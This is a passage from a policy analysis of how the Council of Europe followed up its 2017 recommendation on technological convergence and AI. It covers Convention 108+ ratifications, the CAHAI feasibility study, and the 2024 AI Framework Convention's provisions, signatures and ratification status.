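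The recommendation probably contributed little to the protocol. The drafters had written the rights on automated decisions and reasoning before the Assembly voted, and the protocol's preamble refers to three Assembly texts, from 2011, 2014 and November 2017, but not to Recommendation 2102. The Assembly may have added some pressure at the end.

Governments have been slow to ratify the protocol. It could enter into force once every party to the original convention had ratified it or, from 11 October 2023, once 38 of them had. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council of Europe's monthly list, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows no further ratification in September, October or early November. So in late 2026, more than eight years after the ministers adopted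 it, the protocol was still four ratifications short of entering into force.

Most of the governments that have not ratified the protocol are not hostile to it. *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists twelve signatories that have not ratified. They include Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and ratification by any four of these five would be enough to bring it into force. Norway has not ratified either, but it has applied the protocol provisionally since February 2019. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia and Lithuania have ratified and declared that they would apply it while they wait for the others.

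The delay probably makes little difference to people in the EU, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and includes a right to human intervention in important automated decisions. But the ministers had offered the update as their main answer on accountability, and it still has no general legal force as a treaty between states.

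### Work through the other committees

The data protection committee did the work it had promised for 2018 and 2019, publishing guidelines on AI on Data Protection Day, 28 January 2019. The Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* gives their purpose as ensuring that AI applications do not undermine the right to data protection. The committee addressed them to policy makers, developers, manufacturers and service providers. The guidelines apply to developers and manufacturers even when someone else controls the data, while the convention's duties often do not. They are the kind of instrument the Assembly had wanted, but they are not binding and cover only one right.

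At its June 2026 meeting, the committee continued drafting guidelines on neuroscience, one of the fields the Assembly had named in paragraph 8, and on systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (Council of Europe, *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)*, 2026). It also urged states to ratify Convention 108+ as soon as possible, much as its bureau had urged the ministers in 2017 to finish it.

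For bioethics, the ministers relied on a conference already planned for October 2017 to mark the Oviedo Convention's twentieth anniversary. It was to cover genetics, brain technologies, and big data in health. Afterwards the bioethics committee was to write a strategic action plan, provided the ministers approved its terms of reference. The plan was meant to protect vulnerable groups better, address human rights problems raised by new technologies, especially in genetics, and help train professionals. The committee would also write guidance on how to hold public debates about biology and medicine, which answered the Assembly's wish for new forms of debate.

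This work was useful, but it mostly concerned the part of technological convergence that bioethics law already covered. The ministers did not take up Le Déaut's idea of extending the Oviedo Convention's principles to technologies that stay outside the body. The bioethics committee could be expected to deal with electrodes implanted in the brain, but wristbands that give lifestyle advice would be left to the data protection committee.

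The Council of Europe launched its disability strategy in Nicosia in March 2017, and a month later the Assembly asked for a framework for care robots within it. The ministers changed the question slightly, replying that further work might give guidance on how people with disabilities could have access to care robots and benefit from them equally. Access is a fair concern, but Le Déaut had also worried about people who are given a robot when they would rather have a nurse.

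Older people without disabilities fall outside that strategy, and here the ministers did slightly better than the Assembly. They invited the Steering Committee for Human Rights to consider the Assembly's concerns in 2018, when the committee was due to review their 2014 recommendation on older people's rights, but did not ask it to produce anything on robots. The committee had offered in June to do more or less what the ministers requested.

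### What became of the two rights

Convention 108+ contains a weaker version of the right to refuse profiling and tracking. A person may object to the processing of personal data at any time, and the processing must then stop unless the controller can show legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the controller. But the person must object "on grounds relating to his or her situation", whereas a right to refuse would require no grounds. The person must also know about the processing, and Le Déaut had pointed out that people usually don't.

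Convention 108+ gives individuals neither the freedom from being influenced nor the right to choose human contact over a robot.

The Dutch government gave both ideas a much fuller answer, because the Dutch parliament had asked it to respond to the Rathenau Institute's report. In March 2018 the interior minister set out the cabinet's position in *Rol van de overheid bij digitale dataverwerking en -uitwisseling II* (Ollongren, 2018). The cabinet argued that human rights norms are broad and that lawmakers and judges can apply them to new technology, so it did not simply accept that existing law was badly prepared for robots and AI. It wanted more research before changing the law.

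The Dutch cabinet thought the first right already existed. The Dutch constitution and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, limit what the state may do, and people can rely on the GDPR's rules on consent and information against companies. The cabinet was answering the Rathenau version of the right, which is a right not to be secretly watched or influenced on a structural basis. Rules that force companies to inform people are a sensible answer to secrecy, but they are less helpful to someone who already knows that a company is profiling her and wants it to stop.

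Even the rules against secret profiling need an enforcer, because people rarely complain about what they have not noticed. The Dutch cabinet planned to raise the national data protection authority's budget by seven million euros a year from 2019, which would nearly double it. The increase may do more for people's privacy than another legal right would.

The cabinet was more sympathetic to meaningful human contact than to the first right. It called such contact a public value with features of a human right, and derived it from human dignity, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Strasbourg court's case law protect. It agreed that robots should improve human relationships and not replace them. It did not propose a right, but planned to include the subject when it asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) for advice on AI.

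Ollongren also saw partial recognition of the idea in the GDPR, which requires human intervention when an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This is a different kind of contact. An old woman who appeals against a computer's decision about her care allowance may get an official to review her file, but that does not give her anyone to talk to while a robot cares for her.

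## From the recommendation to the AI treaty, 2018 to December 2026

The ministers' 2017 reply did not start work on an AI treaty. The Council of Europe nevertheless adopted one in May 2024, the Framework Convention, which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Several non-binding texts led up to it, some of them close to what the Assembly had asked for in Recommendation 2102.

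### Guidelines first, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 the Council of Europe published *Algorithms and Human Rights*, a study of how automated data processing affects human rights and what regulation might follow. A group of experts on internet intermediaries wrote it under the Council of Europe's media committee. The committee was already preparing the study when it commented on Recommendation 2102 in June 2017, so the study did not begin as a response to the Assembly.

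In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body with no connection to the EU's Commission, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) lists its five principles:

- respect for fundamental rights;
- non-discrimination;
- quality and security;
- transparency, impartiality and fairness;
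- control by the user.

CEPEJ also warned that judges might begin to rule the way the software predicts, which it called a "performative effect", and might hand their responsibility to the tool. The charter covers much of what the Assembly had requested in paragraph 9.2, but it does not bind courts, whereas the Assembly had wanted standards "to be complied with".

In a declaration of 13 February 2019, the Committee of Ministers warned that machine learning tools could influence people's emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. Bergamini (2020) reports in *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* that the Committee encouraged states to legislate against illegitimate interference and to teach people to use digital media critically. Le Déaut had raised the same worry about news feeds and e-coaches.

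On 8 April 2020 the ministers adopted a recommendation to governments on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Its attached guidelines are the closest match to what the Assembly had proposed in 2017, in paragraph 9. Under the guidelines, governments should not breach human rights through the systems they build, buy or use. As regulators, they should prevent, detect and remedy violations by companies as well as by public bodies. The ministers also recommended that public and private organisations assess the effects of their systems on human rights. That is more practical than anything in Recommendation 2102, but neither recommendation is binding.

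### CAHAI and the case for a treaty

The decision that led to the treaty came on 17 May 2019. Meeting in Helsinki, the ministers instructed their deputies to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, according to a Council of Europe note from later that year. On 11 September the deputies set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do this. The committee's mandate, set out in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), gave each member government one vote. The Assembly could send representatives at its own expense, but without a vote.

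The Assembly, which had asked for guidelines in 2017, called for binding law in October 2020, a year after CAHAI had started. Its Standing Committee, acting for the full Assembly, adopted two texts based on a report by Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member. In Resolution 2341, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly called on governments to work towards a legally binding instrument. In Recommendation 2181, which has the same title, it asked the ministers to support one, "possibly in the form of a convention". It considered that non-binding instruments and self-regulation had proved insufficient.

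The Assembly also wanted an independent body with the expertise to follow new technology and oversee compliance. Bergamini argued that the body should step in before a system causes harm. Large companies can usually afford a fine, she wrote, and the damage is often very difficult to undo once a technology is in use.

CAHAI finished its feasibility study on 17 December 2020. Two consultants had reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI for the committee and found agreement on general principles but sharp disagreement about practice. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether that meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. CAHAI added that such guidelines depend entirely on the goodwill of those involved. This is a good argument against relying on guidelines alone, including those the Assembly proposed in 2017.

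The Council of Europe study also lists human control and oversight among the principles that existing law did not explicitly secure. The ministers had passed over the Assembly's demand for human control in 2017, but CAHAI, a committee of government representatives, now agreed that there was a gap. It also saw a danger in human oversight, because the person who is supposed to supervise a system can become a "crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine they could hardly influence. An obvious example is the nurse on the night shift, who might count as a care robot's manager under the Assembly's rule on responsibility.

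CAHAI also considered the arguments against a treaty. Detailed obligations might be premature, and governments might refuse to sign a treaty that contained them. If many did sign, rigid rules could hold back useful research. Nor can anyone force a government to ratify a treaty, even one it has voted for.

A framework convention addresses the first of these objections better than the last. States agree on broad principles, decide how to carry them out, and can add detailed protocols later, but people usually cannot invoke such a treaty in court until their own country has legislated. CAHAI cited the Oviedo Convention as an example. The Council of Europe thus ended up with a treaty close to the new convention that van Est and Gerritsen had recommended in 2017.

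On 21 May 2021, in Hamburg, the ministers gave priority to a legal framework and asked their deputies to focus on a binding instrument with general principles. They quoted this decision in *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2021), their reply to the Assembly's 2020 recommendation. CAHAI submitted its final paper that December, and a successor committee negotiated the treaty. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States and Japan, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

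### Was Recommendation 2102 a precursor?

The recommendation came before all of these steps and addressed many of the same issues, but the official documents offer little evidence that it led to the treaty.

| Document | Mention of Recommendation 2102 |
|---|---|
| CAHAI's mandate, September 2019 | None |
| The Assembly's Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181, October 2020 | None |
| CAHAI's feasibility study, December 2020 | Once, in a list of the Assembly's work |
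| Explanatory report to the treaty, 2024 | Absent from the Assembly texts it lists as taken into account |

The single citation gives only the recommendation's title and date. In the next paragraph of the study, CAHAI calls Bergamini's report "of significant relevance" and describes what it proposed. The list in the Council of Europe's explanatory report contains only Assembly texts from 2020, on subjects from policing to driverless vehicles, but it is introduced with "in particular", so it may not be complete. A letter published by PACE (2024) shows that the ministers thanked the Assembly for "its initiatives" when they sent it the draft treaty for an opinion, but they did not say which ones.

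In the feasibility study, the wording is better evidence of the recommendation's influence than the footnote. Among the rights that a treaty might include, CAHAI listed the opportunity "to choose to have contact with a human being rather than a robot". These are the exact words of paragraph 9.4 of the recommendation, which Le Déaut had drafted. The phrase almost certainly came from there, either directly or through another text that had borrowed it.

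CAHAI extended the right beyond older people and people with disabilities, which brought it closer to the Rathenau researchers' original idea. But it allowed exceptions on "competing legitimate overriding grounds", which a care home short of staff might try to invoke. Just above this right, CAHAI listed a right to be excluded from manipulation, individual profiling and predictions, which resembles the rest of 9.4. It also wanted a qualified person to be able to disable any AI system "whenever necessary and possible", a more cautious version of the Assembly's demand in 9.3. These last two ideas were common enough by 2020 that they could have come from sources other than the recommendation.

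So the recommendation probably did influence a line or two of CAHAI's work. None of those lines made it into the treaty.

Other events better explain the decision to have a treaty at all. Thorbjørn Jagland, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, had called for a common approach to AI across the organisation. In February 2019 the Council and the Finnish government held a conference in Helsinki, which concluded that effective supervision of AI must be in place. The ministers gave their instruction less than three months later, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles the same month. The Assembly had not asked for an AI treaty in 2017. It asked for one in 2020, but by then CAHAI was already studying the question. The part of the Hamburg decision that the ministers quoted to the Assembly refers to CAHAI's study, not to the Assembly's texts. The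 2020 texts may have strengthened the case for a treaty, and CAHAI quoted them in its discussion of a convention.

### The 2017 requests and the treaty's articles

The treaty's text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The treaty covers most of the subjects in the Assembly's recommendation, usually in more general terms.

| Request in 2017 | Closest provision in the treaty | What is missing |
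|---|---|---|
| A human being is always responsible (9.1.1) | Accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts (Article 9) | Who is responsible |
| Transparency (9.1) | Transparency and oversight suited to the risk (Article 8) | Details on profiling and the value of data |
| Standards for courts that use AI (9.2) | Protection of judicial independence and access to justice (Article 5) | Standards for the tools themselves |
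| Human control, with power that people can take back (9.3) | Oversight (Article 8) | A power to withdraw or switch off |
| A right to refuse profiling, tracking and influence (9.4) | Dignity and autonomy (Article 7); privacy (Article 11) | A right to refuse |
| A right to choose human contact (9.4) | Notice that one is dealing with a machine (Article 15) | The choice |

The last two gaps follow from a decision that the treaty should apply existing human rights to AI. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, no provision is intended to create new human rights. The Assembly had asked for "the recognition of new rights".

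Under Article 15, governments must "seek to ensure", where appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This would help a confused patient who mistakes a robot for a grandchild, if she can understand and remember what she is told, but it would not entitle her to a human nurse. Article 18 requires governments to take account of the needs of people with disabilities and of children but does not mention older people.

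The treaty is vaguer than the recommendation about who is accountable, but more useful about what happens after a human rights violation. Article 14, on remedies, requires governments to ensure that people affected by an important system can get enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to an authority. However, governments must provide remedies only as far as their other international obligations already require them.

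Article 7 of the treaty covers dignity and autonomy in a single sentence. The Assembly had mentioned dignity in connection with persuasion software, where a government's options are fairly clear. It might, for example, require developers to disclose their methods. The treaty extends the principle to all AI systems within its scope but lets each government choose the measures.

The treaty gives governments this freedom throughout. They must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones. Under the explanatory report, measures can also include guidance, other non-binding measures and industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government may therefore carry out parts of a binding treaty with the kind of instrument that the Assembly requested in 2017 and found insufficient in 2020.

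The Assembly did not get the expert international overseer it wanted either. Each country must have its own independent mechanism to oversee compliance, and governments report to a Conference of the Parties made up of their own representatives.

### Private companies

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that runs a city's benefits software. For other private companies, such as a maker of fitness wristbands, Article 3 lets each government either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Each government must declare which it will do.

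On 18 April 2024 the Assembly unanimously approved the draft but regretted this imbalance between the public and private sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Assembly could only give an opinion at that stage and could not change the text.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report defends flexibility by pointing to the differences between legal systems and the wide variety of uses of AI. Each government may also take account of the "specificities" of the private sector, its own regulations and its national plans for AI. These are fair reasons for letting countries use different methods, and a loose rule also makes it easier for countries with little AI law to join. But they are weaker reasons for letting a country apply different principles to companies, which build most AI systems and supply many of those that governments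 use. Le Déaut's examples of hidden influence, from e-coaches to Facebook's experiment, were nearly all commercial, so the treaty gives governments the most freedom in the area where he saw the most danger.

By October 2026, three signatories had made declarations on how they would cover private companies, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not list them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act of 2024, which already binds companies selling or using AI systems in the EU, so the treaty may change little for those companies.

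### National defence

Article 3 excludes national defence. The negotiators had little choice, because the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute keeps defence outside the organisation's scope. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law.

The treaty therefore does not act on the appeal in paragraph 10 of the recommendation. It does not cover an army that chooses people for drone strikes from their phone records, and it may not cover the intelligence service that collected the records. Such a strike can still violate the European Convention on Human Rights or the laws of war. The Assembly could raise the subject in 2017 because it was only appealing to governments, not drafting obligations for them.

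On 13 November 2026, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official who advises governments and can criticise them publicly, returned to the subject with a statement on AI in conflict. This is a wider topic than the automated targeting in paragraph 10. Neither text is binding, and a government that ignored both would not breach the Framework Convention.

### Signatures and ratifications

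The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month.

On 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories. Ten had signed on the opening day in Vilnius, and Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU.

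Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty still needed four of its five required ratifications, including all three required from Council of Europe member states, since the EU is not a member. It was not in force in early December 2026. Even if the four missing ratifications had arrived the day after the database's list, the waiting period would have lasted until February 2027. Nobody had ratified the treaty by the end of 2025, so some websites are wrong to report that it entered into force that year.

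None of the 27 EU states has signed the treaty separately. If they continue to leave it to the EU, the three required ratifications by Council of Europe member states will have to come from the other 19. Of those, 15 have signed, but none had ratified by late October.
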